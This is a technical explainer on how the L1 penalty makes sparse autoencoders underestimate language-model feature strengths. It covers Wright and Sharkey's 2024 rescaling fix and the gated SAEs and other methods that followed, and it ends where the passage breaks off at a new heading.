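# Feature suppression in sparse autoencoders: Wright and Sharkey's 2024 finding and the methods that followed

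## Sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty before 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers hope that each item stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the language of court cases. The SAEs of 2023 kept these sums short with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the total strength of the items in use. Since February 2024 researchers have known that this penalty also makes an SAE underestimate how strongly each item is present, an error called "feature suppression" or "shrinkage".

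### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, that later layers use as input. In Pythia-70M, a small open model that many SAE papers use for testing, the vectors passed between layers have 512 numbers each.

Such a vector is hard to interpret one number at a time. In some layers each number is the output of a single neuron, and most neurons respond to more than one property of the text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

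The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these extra directions, but because they overlap a little, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

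Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Five directions cannot all line up with two axes, so a neuron in such a layer has to respond to several features.

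Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues point out that this can happen when features have perpendicular directions that are at an angle to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models they had trained to activate one neuron at a time, which rules superposition out. They explain this with an example of one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This result helped persuade the team to stop trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and instead look for feature directions inside an ordinary trained model.

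### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE is a tool for finding those directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

The matrix W_e has one row per feature. Multiplying it by x gives one number per feature, which is large when x points in roughly the same direction as that feature's row. The bias b_e adds a constant to each number. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that this constant is negative in practice, so it acts as a threshold that keeps weakly matching features off. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. After this step, most entries of f are exactly zero, and each remaining entry gives the strength of one feature on this token.

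The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

y = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. To produce the output y, the decoder multiplies each column by its feature's activation, adds up the results, and adds an offset b_d that is the same for all inputs. If thirty features are active, y is the sum of thirty scaled directions and the offset. The output should be close to x.

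The two 2023 papers set up the autoencoder slightly differently. Bricken and colleagues subtract b_d from x before encoding, which is equivalent to choosing a different b_e. Cunningham and colleagues use the transpose of the encoder matrix as the decoder matrix and leave out b_d.

The list f is normally much longer than x. Bricken and colleagues decomposed vectors of 512 numbers into between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied a run with 4,096 features most closely. Endless combinations of 4,096 directions add up to the same 512 numbers, so the problem is solvable only if the combination is required to have very few nonzero entries. Finding the best such combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, and the encoder approximates it in a single pass that takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred the encoder to stronger algorithms partly because it scales to billions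 of training vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

### Why L1, and why unit length

Training adjusts the matrices and biases so as to lower a loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − y‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the SAE's output. The second is the L1 penalty. Since feature activations are never negative, ‖f‖₁ is simply their sum, and λ is a constant that the researcher sets. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues tried a range of values and found a smooth trade-off, with no bend in the curve to mark a correct setting. (Values of λ do not carry over from one paper to another. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, average the squared error over the entries of the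 vector but sum the penalty.)

Researchers wanted to keep L0, the number of active features, low. But SAEs learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter and then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A tiny change in an activation, such as from 3.0 to 2.9, doesn't change the number of active features. That number changes only when an activation reaches zero, where it jumps. The slope of L0 is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent can't use it to determine how to adjust the parameters. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason that L0 can be used to measure an SAE but not to train it directly.

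The L1 penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. Training therefore lowers each activation until lowering it further would increase the reconstruction error by at least as much as it reduces the penalty. Features that contribute little to the reconstruction end up at zero.

However, the L1 penalty is a flawed substitute for L0. L0 counts an active feature once whether its activation is 0.5 or 50, while L1 penalizes the larger activation a hundred times more. L1 therefore penalizes how strongly a feature activates as well as whether it activates, though sparsity only requires penalizing whether it activates.

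There was still decent evidence that the L1 penalty worked. Both 2023 teams built on Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which tested a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty on artificial data whose true features were known. Cunningham and colleagues cite that report, along with theoretical work, for the claim that the penalty can recover the features that generated the data. That claim is about the feature vectors, and an SAE can find a feature's direction but misestimate how strongly the feature is active.

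Training can also lower the L1 penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. For example, if a feature has an activation of 4 and a decoder column of length 1, halving the activation and doubling the column's length leaves the decoder's output unchanged but halves the feature's contribution to the penalty. Repeating this could bring the penalty close to zero with the same number of features active. To prevent this, both 2023 teams fixed the length of every decoder column at 1. Bricken and colleagues found that removing the part of each gradient step that would change a column's length worked slightly better than only rescaling the columns afterwards.

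With the lengths fixed, a feature's strength depends only on its activation, so the penalty can fall only if features switch off or the ones that stay on activate more weakly.

### What the 2023 papers found, and the gap they left

Two papers set the standard recipe for training SAEs, one by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2023 and the other by Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic in October. Cunningham's team worked mainly with Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M, on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activation vectors. The Anthropic team trained on 8 billion vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model.

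Both found features that were much easier to interpret than neurons. At Anthropic, an annotator scored neurons and features on a scale up to 14 without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5.

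Both teams reported that their SAEs reconstructed the activations imperfectly. Cunningham and colleagues measured the damage by replacing Pythia-70M's activation vectors at layer 2 with the SAE's output and computing the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, and a model with a perplexity of 25 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 25 tokens. The replacement raised perplexity from 25 to 40. This means the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) fell from 4% to 2.5%, a large drop for a change to a single layer.

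Bricken and colleagues compared the extra loss from inserting the SAE's output with the extra loss from setting the layer to zero. By this measure, their main SAE recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and their largest, with 131,072 features and a weak L1 penalty, recovered 94.5%. They considered these percentages overestimates because a model with a layer zeroed out is an especially poor baseline.

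Neither paper reports that feature activations came out too small. Cunningham and colleagues took the gap to mean that their features "fail to capture all the information in a layer's activations", and proposed trying other architectures or training on the model's outputs. Bricken and colleagues expected that a long tail of rare features remained to be found. They observed that a lower L1 coefficient reduces the loss, which is equally consistent with shrinkage and with too few active features. They also worried that the L1 penalty might favour overly specific features, such as one for the word "the" in physics texts, over separate features for "the" and for physics, and they listed alternatives to L1 among their ideas for future work.

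The measurements in use were unlikely to expose the problem. Reconstruction error and perplexity get worse both when a feature is missing and when it is present but too weak, so a bad score does not distinguish the two. The automated interpretability scores could not detect the problem at all. To produce these scores, a language model writes a description of a feature and then predicts its activations from the description, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Both teams first converted the activations to a scale of about ten steps, so halving every activation of a feature would not change its score.

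### What statisticians already knew

The same penalty had been a standard tool in statistics since the 1990s, and statisticians knew that it shrinks magnitudes. Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of predictors, and ordinary least squares picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimise the squared error. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, added a limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is equivalent to an L1 penalty. "Lasso" stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". The method sets some coefficients to exactly zero, which selects a subset of predictors, and shrinks the rest.

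Tibshirani's own example shows Lasso both dropping predictors and shrinking the coefficients of those it keeps. He predicted the level of a prostate cancer marker from eight clinical measurements. Lasso kept three: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Best-subset selection, an older method that keeps or drops each predictor outright, chose the same three. But subset selection tended to give them larger coefficients than the full least-squares fit did, while Lasso gave them smaller ones. Tibshirani considered some shrinkage a benefit, because a little bias can make predictions from noisy data more stable.

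If the decoder is fixed, minimising the 2023 SAE loss for a single activation vector x is a Lasso problem with non-negative coefficients. The columns of W_d are the predictors, x is the outcome, and the feature activations are the coefficients. The main difference is that an SAE's encoder estimates the coefficients in one pass, whereas a statistician would solve for them separately for each vector.

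Statisticians who wanted Lasso's selection without its shrinkage used Lasso only to choose the predictors, then refitted those predictors by ordinary least squares. (Nicolai Meinshausen's "relaxed Lasso" is a more general version, in which the second fit may keep a weaker penalty.) In *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010) proved that refitting has a smaller bias than Lasso and that its error shrinks at least as fast as Lasso's as the amount of data grows. This holds even when Lasso misses some relevant predictors, intuitively because the ones it misses have fairly small coefficients. If Lasso catches every relevant predictor and keeps few others, refitting can be strictly better. In simulations with 100 observations and 500 predictors, of which five mattered, refitting clearly beat plain Lasso when the signal was moderately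 strong.

The remedy works because the penalised fit only chooses the predictors, and a second, unpenalised fit sets their coefficients. The 2023 SAE recipe had no second fit. Researchers kept the penalty on until the end of training and used the resulting feature activations without correcting them.

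## The February 2024 post: measuring shrinkage and correcting it after training

In February 2024 Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey showed that SAEs shrink feature activations much as Lasso shrinks coefficients, and they adapted the statisticians' second fit to correct the error. They published the work on the forum LessWrong on 16 February as *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, later retitled more cautiously as *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. Wright did the research in the winter 2023–24 round of MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. His mentor was Sharkey, who had co-written both Conjecture's report and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

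Wright and Sharkey trained their own SAEs on Pythia-70M, using the loss and unit-length decoder columns that were standard at the time. Their measurements are therefore limited to this setup in one small model, and they did not test Anthropic's SAEs.

### Why the penalty subtracts a constant

The post writes the training loss as

L = ‖y − x‖²/d + c‖f‖₁

where d is the number of entries in the activation vector and c sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying everything by d gives the 2023 loss with λ = cd.

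Suppose that an activation vector contains a single feature of true strength g, and that the SAE has already learned the feature's direction. The decoder column has length 1, so if the SAE gives the feature an activation of a, the squared distance between input and output is (a − g)². The loss is then

(a − g)²/d + ca

At a = g the reconstruction is perfect, but the penalty makes a slightly lower activation cheaper. The loss is lowest where its derivative, 2(a − g)/d + c, equals zero, which gives

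a = g − cd/2

If the result is negative, the best activation is zero.

The SAE therefore underestimates every feature by the same amount. In the post's experiments c was 0.002 and d was 512, which makes that amount 0.512. A feature of strength 5 gets an activation of 4.488, about 10% too low, and a feature of strength 2 gets 1.488, about 26% too low. A feature of strength 0.4 gets zero, so the SAE misses it.

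How often the feature occurs doesn't affect the amount of shrinkage. If it is present on a fraction p of tokens, the average loss is p times the expression above, and multiplying by p doesn't move the minimum. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later illustrated shrinkage with the same one-feature case, using a penalty of 1 and a feature of strength 1, for which the SAE outputs 1/2.

The derivation assumes that features don't overlap, and the amount of shrinkage changes when they do. For example, if two features are active together and the cosine of the angle between their directions is 0.5, the same calculation gives a shrinkage of 0.341 for each instead of 0.512, provided both stay on. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, so the formula can only be approximate in a real model.

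### Shrinkage in Pythia-70M

Nobody knows the true strengths of the features in a language model, so Wright and Sharkey could not compare them with the SAE's activations directly. Instead, they measured the L2 ratio, the length of the SAE's output vector divided by the length of its input vector. If most activations are too small, the output should be shorter than the input, giving a ratio below 1.

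Wright and Sharkey trained one SAE on the residual stream after each of Pythia-70M's six layers. Each SAE had 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. They trained each one on six passes through 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. L0 ranged from about 13 in the first layer to about 80 in the last. The average L2 ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

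An output that is 11% to 16% too short fits the theory, but the L2 ratio is an indirect measure. An SAE that lacks a feature also produces a shorter output, even if every activation it does report is correct. (Rajamanoharan and colleagues soon replaced the ratio with a measure that allows for this.)

The post does not explain why the last layer was different. The reason may be that activations are larger there, since subtracting a constant matters less when activations are large. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a follow-up post from April, predicts instead that suppression should be worse for longer input vectors. Like the original derivation, it assumes that active features are nearly perpendicular. But on that assumption, if every feature's strength doubles while c stays fixed, the amount subtracted from each is still only 0.512, so the L2 ratio moves closer to 1.

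### Rescaling with a frozen encoder

To correct a trained SAE, Wright and Sharkey gave each feature a scale factor, a number that multiplies its activation on the way from the encoder to the decoder:

y = W_d (s ⊙ f) + b_d

Here s is the list of scale factors, and ⊙ multiplies each entry of s by the matching entry of f. They then continued training without the L1 penalty, leaving only the reconstruction error in the loss.

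Without the penalty, nothing in the loss keeps features switched off, so the remedy depends on freezing the encoder, which decides which features are active on each token. The method resembles refitting after Lasso, as the post notes, but it is cruder because it gives each feature a single factor for all tokens, whereas a true refit would choose new activations for every activation vector.

Wright and Sharkey compared six variants, which differ in what was trained along with the scale factors. As a control, they continued the original training, including its penalty, on the same number of tokens. The table gives averages over the six layers. The perplexity gap is the rise in Pythia-70M's perplexity from inserting the SAE's output.

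| Variant | Trained along with the scale factors | Cut in reconstruction error | Cut in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Nothing | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Unrotated Decoder | Decoder offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Decoder | Decoder matrix and offset | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Unrotated Encoder | Encoder biases | Sparsity lost | Sparsity lost |
| Encoder | Encoder matrix and biases | Sparsity lost | Sparsity lost |
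| Unrotated All | Encoder biases and decoder offset | Sparsity lost | Sparsity lost |
| Baseline (control) | No scale factors; original training continued | 0.2% | 0.5% |

All three variants that trained any part of the encoder activated far more features per token, even when training changed only the biases. The one-feature case suggests why. An encoder can subtract cd/2 from a feature by lowering the feature's bias, which also keeps faint interference from activating the feature. Training without the penalty favors a higher bias, which lets the interference activate the feature again.

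Among the variants that left the encoder unchanged, "Scale" is the most conservative. It changes neither the directions of the features nor the tokens on which they are active, so in theory it does not change their interpretation. "Decoder" produced about 1.5 times as much improvement, but it also rotated the features. The average cosine similarity between a feature's old and new directions was 0.983, or an angle of about 11 degrees. Weak or frequent features rotated more.

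Most variants stopped improving after 20 to 30 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with the 600 million used in the original training, though Wright and Sharkey caution that very rare features may need longer.

Pythia-70M's own perplexity on this text was about 38, according to Wright's comment on the post. Inserting the original layer 5 SAE raised it to 67.6, while inserting the SAE fine-tuned with "Decoder" instead raised it to 61.8, so fine-tuning closed about a fifth of the gap. Fine-tuning also reduced the reconstruction error from 0.0645 to 0.0582 and raised the L2 ratio from 0.868 to 0.929. L0 stayed at 49.78 because the encoder was frozen.

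The last layer's improvement is harder to explain. Its L2 ratio was already 0.995 and rose only to 1.001, yet it improved more than any other layer. Perplexity fell from 73.2 to 61.3, closing about a third of the gap, and reconstruction error fell by 12%. Lengthening the output can't account for this. The ratio describes the whole vector, so some features may have been too weak while others were too strong. "Decoder" can also reduce the error by changing the features' directions, whether or not their activations had shrunk.

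This also makes the results for the other layers harder to interpret. In the control, extra training under the old loss brought almost no improvement, so the gains came from the change of method. But the control kept the penalty and the old architecture, so it can't show how much of the gain came from undoing shrinkage and how much came from fitting the decoder to reconstruction alone. The "Scale" figures are the better guide to shrinkage, since that variant could only make existing activations larger or smaller.

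### Weak features and frequent features

The formula also predicts that weak features need larger scale factors than strong ones, regardless of how often they activate. Restoring 1.488 to 2 takes a factor of 1.34, while restoring 4.488 to 5 takes only 1.11.

Wright and Sharkey checked this on layer 5, using the "Decoder" variant and leaving out features that were almost never active. They report similar results for the other layers. The correlation between a feature's rescaling and the logarithm of its average strength was −0.710, so weaker features did need more rescaling. The theory predicted no correlation with the logarithm of frequency, but it was 0.786, so features that were active more often also needed more rescaling.

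If weak features also tend to be frequent, one correlation could be a by-product of the other. The post therefore gives partial correlations, which measure the relationship with one variable while holding the other constant. These were −0.501 for strength and 0.652 for frequency, so neither correlation was just a by-product of the other.

A second check measured how much fine-tuning added to each feature's average activation. If the penalty subtracts the same constant from every feature, fine-tuning should add that constant back regardless of the feature's strength. The plain correlation with strength was close to zero, at −0.078. With frequency held constant, however, it was 0.378, and the partial correlation with frequency was 0.646. Weak features do lose a larger share of their strength, as the formula predicts, but fine-tuning did not add the same constant to every feature.

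Wright and Sharkey had considered regression dilution as one way in which frequency could matter. In regression dilution, noise in a predictor makes its estimated coefficient too small. Suppose an outcome rises by exactly 1 for each unit of some quantity, but measurements of the quantity include random error. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the quantity, regression will estimate a slope of 0.8. The smaller slope fits the noisy measurements best because part of their variation is unrelated to the outcome.

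An SAE's encoder measures features with noise because overlapping features interfere with one another. Interference makes up a larger share of a rare feature's apparent activity, so dilution should make rare features look weaker, regardless of the L1 penalty. Wright and Sharkey did not expect decoder fine-tuning to correct this, since the noise enters in the encoder, which was frozen. They therefore still predicted that a feature's frequency would have no relationship with the amount of rescaling.

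The post does not explain the observed relationship, but false activations may be part of the reason. Fine-tuning sets each feature's scale factor to minimise reconstruction error. If a feature often activates by mistake, a larger factor also enlarges the mistakes, so the best factor stays low even if the penalty has shrunk the feature's genuine activations. A frequent feature with fewer false activations can recover more of what it lost. If this is right, the scale factors understate how much the penalty shrank rare features.

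### Why not add the constant back?

In the comments, a reader named Jiaxing Wu asked why Wright and Sharkey used scaling when they could have compensated for the missing cd/2 analytically. Nobody replied, but the question is a good one, because the theory describes activations that are too small by a constant amount, and scaling changes each activation in proportion to its size.

Suppose a feature has strength 2 on some tokens and 5 on equally many others, and the SAE gives it activations of 1.488 and 4.488. Adding 0.512 whenever the feature is active would correct both exactly. Multiplying by a single factor can't correct both. The factor with the smallest squared error, about 1.14, gives 1.69 and 5.10, so the weaker activation is still too low and the stronger is now slightly too high.

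The measurements are a reason to be cautious about adding the constant, however. The formula holds for features that don't overlap, and the amounts that fine-tuning added back varied with frequency. Adding 0.512 to everything would also greatly boost faint activations caused by interference. The advantage of a learned factor is that training fits it to each feature's actual behaviour. None of the six variants learned a separate constant for each feature, which would combine the two ideas.

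### How much of the error was shrinkage

A rough calculation suggests that shrinkage should account for more of the error than fine-tuning removed. In layer 5, about 50 features are active on each token. If each were too weak by 0.512 and none overlapped, their combined squared error would be about 13, or 0.0255 when divided by the 512 dimensions. That is about 40% of the SAE's reconstruction error of 0.0645, assuming the post divides the error by d in its results as it does in the loss. Fine-tuning with "Decoder" removed only 10% of the reconstruction error. Overlap between features, false alarms and the wrong form of correction could all contribute to the difference.

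In an artificial setting where the features are known, correcting the activations works much better. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on a toy network that had to fit 32 features into eight dimensions. Bal then kept the set of active features fixed and re-optimised their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5%, which closed 91% of the SAE's reconstruction gap. The result is strong evidence for the mechanism, but much weaker evidence of how much of the error shrinkage causes in a language model, where an SAE may also be missing many features.

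Some of the damage that SAEs do to a model's predictions has a cause other than shrinkage. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) compared replacing an activation vector with the SAE's output to replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. In every layer, the SAE's output changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, and Gurnee found that shrinkage was not the reason. Rescaling the SAE's output can bring it closer to the original vector, but this result gives no reason to expect rescaling to remove the excess damage.

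Other researchers nevertheless took up the post's work within months. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) repeats the g − cd/2 formula and applies the "Decoder" recipe, with a frozen encoder and no penalty, to SAEs after pruning some of their features. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with pointing out the problem in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey recommend rescaling to anyone who wants to insert an SAE's output into a running model, unless they can find another way to reduce suppression. Preventing shrinkage during training could also help features that rescaling cannot, because an activation that the penalty has pushed to zero stays at zero when multiplied by any factor.

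## Gated sparse autoencoders: confining the L1 penalty to feature detection

Wright and Sharkey trained with the L1 penalty and corrected some of the resulting feature suppression afterwards. In the same months, teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed the training. Anthropic tried new formulas for the penalty, while DeepMind kept the L1 formula but applied it to only part of the encoder.

### Two new penalties at Anthropic

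The February edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, describes SAEs trained with a different penalty on each feature activation a:

(A/B) tanh(Ba)

A and B are positive constants. The tanh function rises almost linearly near zero, then levels off at 1. For a barely active feature, the penalty grows by about A per unit of activation, as an L1 penalty of strength A would. For a strongly active feature, the curve is nearly flat. With B = 1, the slope at an activation of 3 is only about 1% of the slope at zero, so training can barely reduce the penalty by shrinking that activation.

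The new penalty improved the usual measures, with SAEs preserving more of the language model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to a large number of features that were active very often, some of them on more than 10% of inputs. Varying A, B and the architecture did not help. One theory was that L1 keeps features rare because it also penalises strong activations. In its simplest form, this theory implies that a strong enough tanh penalty should also eliminate the very frequent features, but the penalty did not eliminate them. The team set the tanh penalty aside and called Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning a promising direction.

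In the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team described a new standard recipe, which multiplies each activation in the L1 penalty by the length of the feature's decoder column:

λ Σ f_i ‖W_d,i‖

Halving an activation and doubling its column's length now leaves the penalty unchanged, so the columns no longer need a fixed length. Anthropic considered this the most important change since its 2023 paper. With the full recipe, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training.

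However, the change does not remove shrinkage. A feature's contribution to the output is its activation times its column length, and the penalty still adds λ to the loss for each unit of that contribution. In the one-feature case, the contribution that minimises the loss is still λ/2 too small. Anthropic listed shrinkage as something still to improve and suggested that a correction after training, such as Wright and Sharkey's, might help. The team had chosen its changes mainly by whether they lowered the training loss, which is a poor guide here because shrunken activations minimise that loss.

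### Separate paths for detection and strength

Later in April, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the gated SAE. An SAE's encoder both detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are. Sparsity depends only on detection, but the L1 penalty distorts both, so the gated SAE gives each task its own path through the encoder.

The gating path computes a pre-activation π for every feature, and the feature is on if π is positive:

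π = W_gate (x − b_d) + b_gate

The magnitude path computes the strength:

m = ReLU(W_mag (x − b_d) + b_mag)

The feature activation is m if the gate is open and zero if it is closed. The decoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE.

Two separate encoder matrices would increase the SAE's parameters by about 50%. To avoid this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made each row of W_mag a multiple of the matching row of W_gate. The multiple is e^r, where r is a number learned for each feature. A gated SAE then needs only two more parameters per feature than an ordinary one, r and a second bias. (With shared weights, the two paths are equivalent to a single encoder with an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero.)

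In Wright and Sharkey's setup, the penalty lowered every activation by 0.512. Suppose a gate has learned the same bias, so that its pre-activation is the feature's strength minus 0.512, while the magnitude path has r = 0 and no bias. A feature of strength 2 gets a pre-activation of 1.488, which opens the gate, and the magnitude path outputs 2. A feature of strength 5 likewise comes out as 5. Interference of 0.4 gets a pre-activation of −0.112, so the gate stays closed. A single scale factor could not have corrected both genuine activations.

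Because the weights are shared, the penalty still influences the encoder directions used to estimate strength. This seems to do little harm, since a version that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained with two fully independent encoders performed slightly worse. Removing r, so that the two paths could differ only in their biases, also slightly reduced performance.

### Training the gate

A gate is either open or closed, so its output, like L0, gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The loss therefore uses the pre-activations to train the gate:

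L = ‖x − y‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − y_aux‖²

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, with y built from the magnitude path's strengths. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive pre-activations. The third, the auxiliary term, uses y_aux, which is the decoder's output when those pre-activations are used as the feature activations.

Without the auxiliary term, the penalty would push the pre-activations down and nothing would reward a gate for opening when its feature is present, so the simplest way to lower the loss would be to close the gates. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) removed the term from a close relative of the gated SAE. 98% of the features died and only about two were active per token, regardless of the penalty's strength.

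The second and third terms together are the 2023 SAE loss, applied to the gate, so the gate learns to detect features much as an ordinary SAE does, and its pre-activations shrink in the same way. The shrinkage is harmless as long as the pre-activations only open and close gates. But if the auxiliary term could also train the decoder, the decoder would adapt to the shrunken values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by computing y_aux with a frozen copy of the decoder, and found that unfreezing it made the results worse.

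Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by 50%. Total training time usually grows by much less, because much of it goes into generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

### Reconstruction and interpretability

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on the one-layer model GELU-1L, on Pythia-2.8B, and on Gemma-7B, an open Google model with 7 billion parameters. In the two larger models, they tested several layers and three sites in each: the residual stream, the attention output, and the output of the MLP, the layer's block of neurons. Gated SAEs use more compute than ordinary SAEs with the same number of features, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features to match.

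At every site in Pythia-2.8B, gated SAEs preserved more of the model's performance at a given L0. At many sites they needed half as many active features to match an ordinary SAE. The results for Gemma-7B were similar but less uniform, with one exception among the residual-stream and MLP sites.

Anthropic's tanh penalty had also done well on these measures, so the interpretability of the features needed a separate check. Raters scored 342 randomly chosen features, with five raters for Pythia-2.8B and seven for Gemma-7B. Without knowing which kind of SAE a feature came from, they judged whether its behaviour had an explanation, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = .060, narrowly missing the conventional threshold for significance.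 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues add in the NeurIPS version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, that all the raters were authors or their colleagues. The study shows no sign of the damage to interpretability that tanh caused, but it can't establish that gating makes features easier to interpret.

### A better measure of shrinkage

To find out whether gating removed shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed a measure that would not confuse it with other errors. They asked what single factor, applied to all of an SAE's outputs, would minimise the reconstruction error. If the best factor is 1/γ, then γ is the relative reconstruction bias. An SAE whose outputs would improve by being 25% longer has a γ of 0.8. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

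γ = E‖y‖² / E[x · y]

where E stands for the average over activation vectors.

The L2 ratio would be a good measure of shrinkage if a perfect score were always 1. But an SAE that makes any errors at all should produce outputs shorter than its inputs. When γ = 1, the formula above implies that

E‖y‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x − y‖²

so the mean squared length of the outputs falls short of that of the inputs by exactly the reconstruction error.

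Suppose that every input is the sum of two perpendicular features and that the SAE has learned only one of them. The learned feature accounts for 80% of the input's squared length, and the SAE recovers its strength exactly. The error is then 20% of the squared length, and the output is √0.8, or about 0.89, times as long as the input. The learned feature has not shrunk, so γ is 1. Stretching the output to the full length of the input would increase the error from 20% to about 21%.

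The same holds for any SAE with γ = 1 and an error of 20%, if the ratio is taken between root-mean-square lengths. The resulting ratio is close to those in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, which were 0.84 to 0.89 in the first five layers. Wright and Sharkey did not compute γ, but by inference, errors of about 21% to 29% of the mean squared input length would produce their ratios with no shrinkage.

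Their fine-tuned SAEs can be used to estimate how much of the shortfall was shrinkage. The "Decoder" variant trained the whole decoder on reconstruction error alone, so after convergence no overall rescaling could have reduced the error further, and γ should have been about 1. The L2 ratios in those five layers were still 0.92 to 0.98. If these are the ratios to expect without shrinkage, then shrinkage caused between 45% and 80% of the original shortfall, depending on the layer, and imperfect reconstruction caused the rest. The estimate is rough, partly because fine-tuning also improved the feature directions and partly because the post averages the ratios of individual tokens, which can differ from the root-mean-square ratio. In the last layer the fine-tuned ratio was 1.001, which would be impossible for a root-mean-square ratio at γ = 1.

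Ordinary SAEs shrank their outputs, as measured by γ, and a stronger L1 penalty increased the shrinkage. Gated SAEs had a γ close to 1 in both GELU-1L and Pythia-2.8B.

Since γ describes the output as a whole, it could equal 1 even if some features were too weak and others too strong. Checking individual features requires artificial data with known strengths, which Wieciech and colleagues used to test their sign-aware gated SAE. This variant allows negative activations, so one feature can represent two opposites, such as pressure that is too high or too low. They calculated the factor by which the estimated strengths must be multiplied to match the true ones. Unlike with γ, values above 1 indicate shrinkage. The factor was about 1.25 for an SAE that allowed negative activations but shrank them in the classical way, and between 1.04 and 1.06 for the sign-aware gated SAE. An ordinary gated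 SAE with twice as many features scored between 1.02 and 1.04.

On activations from real language models, the sign-aware SAE's median factors were much higher, at about 2 to 3. Wieciech and colleagues attribute this to how the gate selects active features, not to L1 shrinkage. The true features in these activations are unknown, so the results on artificial data are stronger evidence that gating works as intended.

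### Why correcting the strengths was not enough

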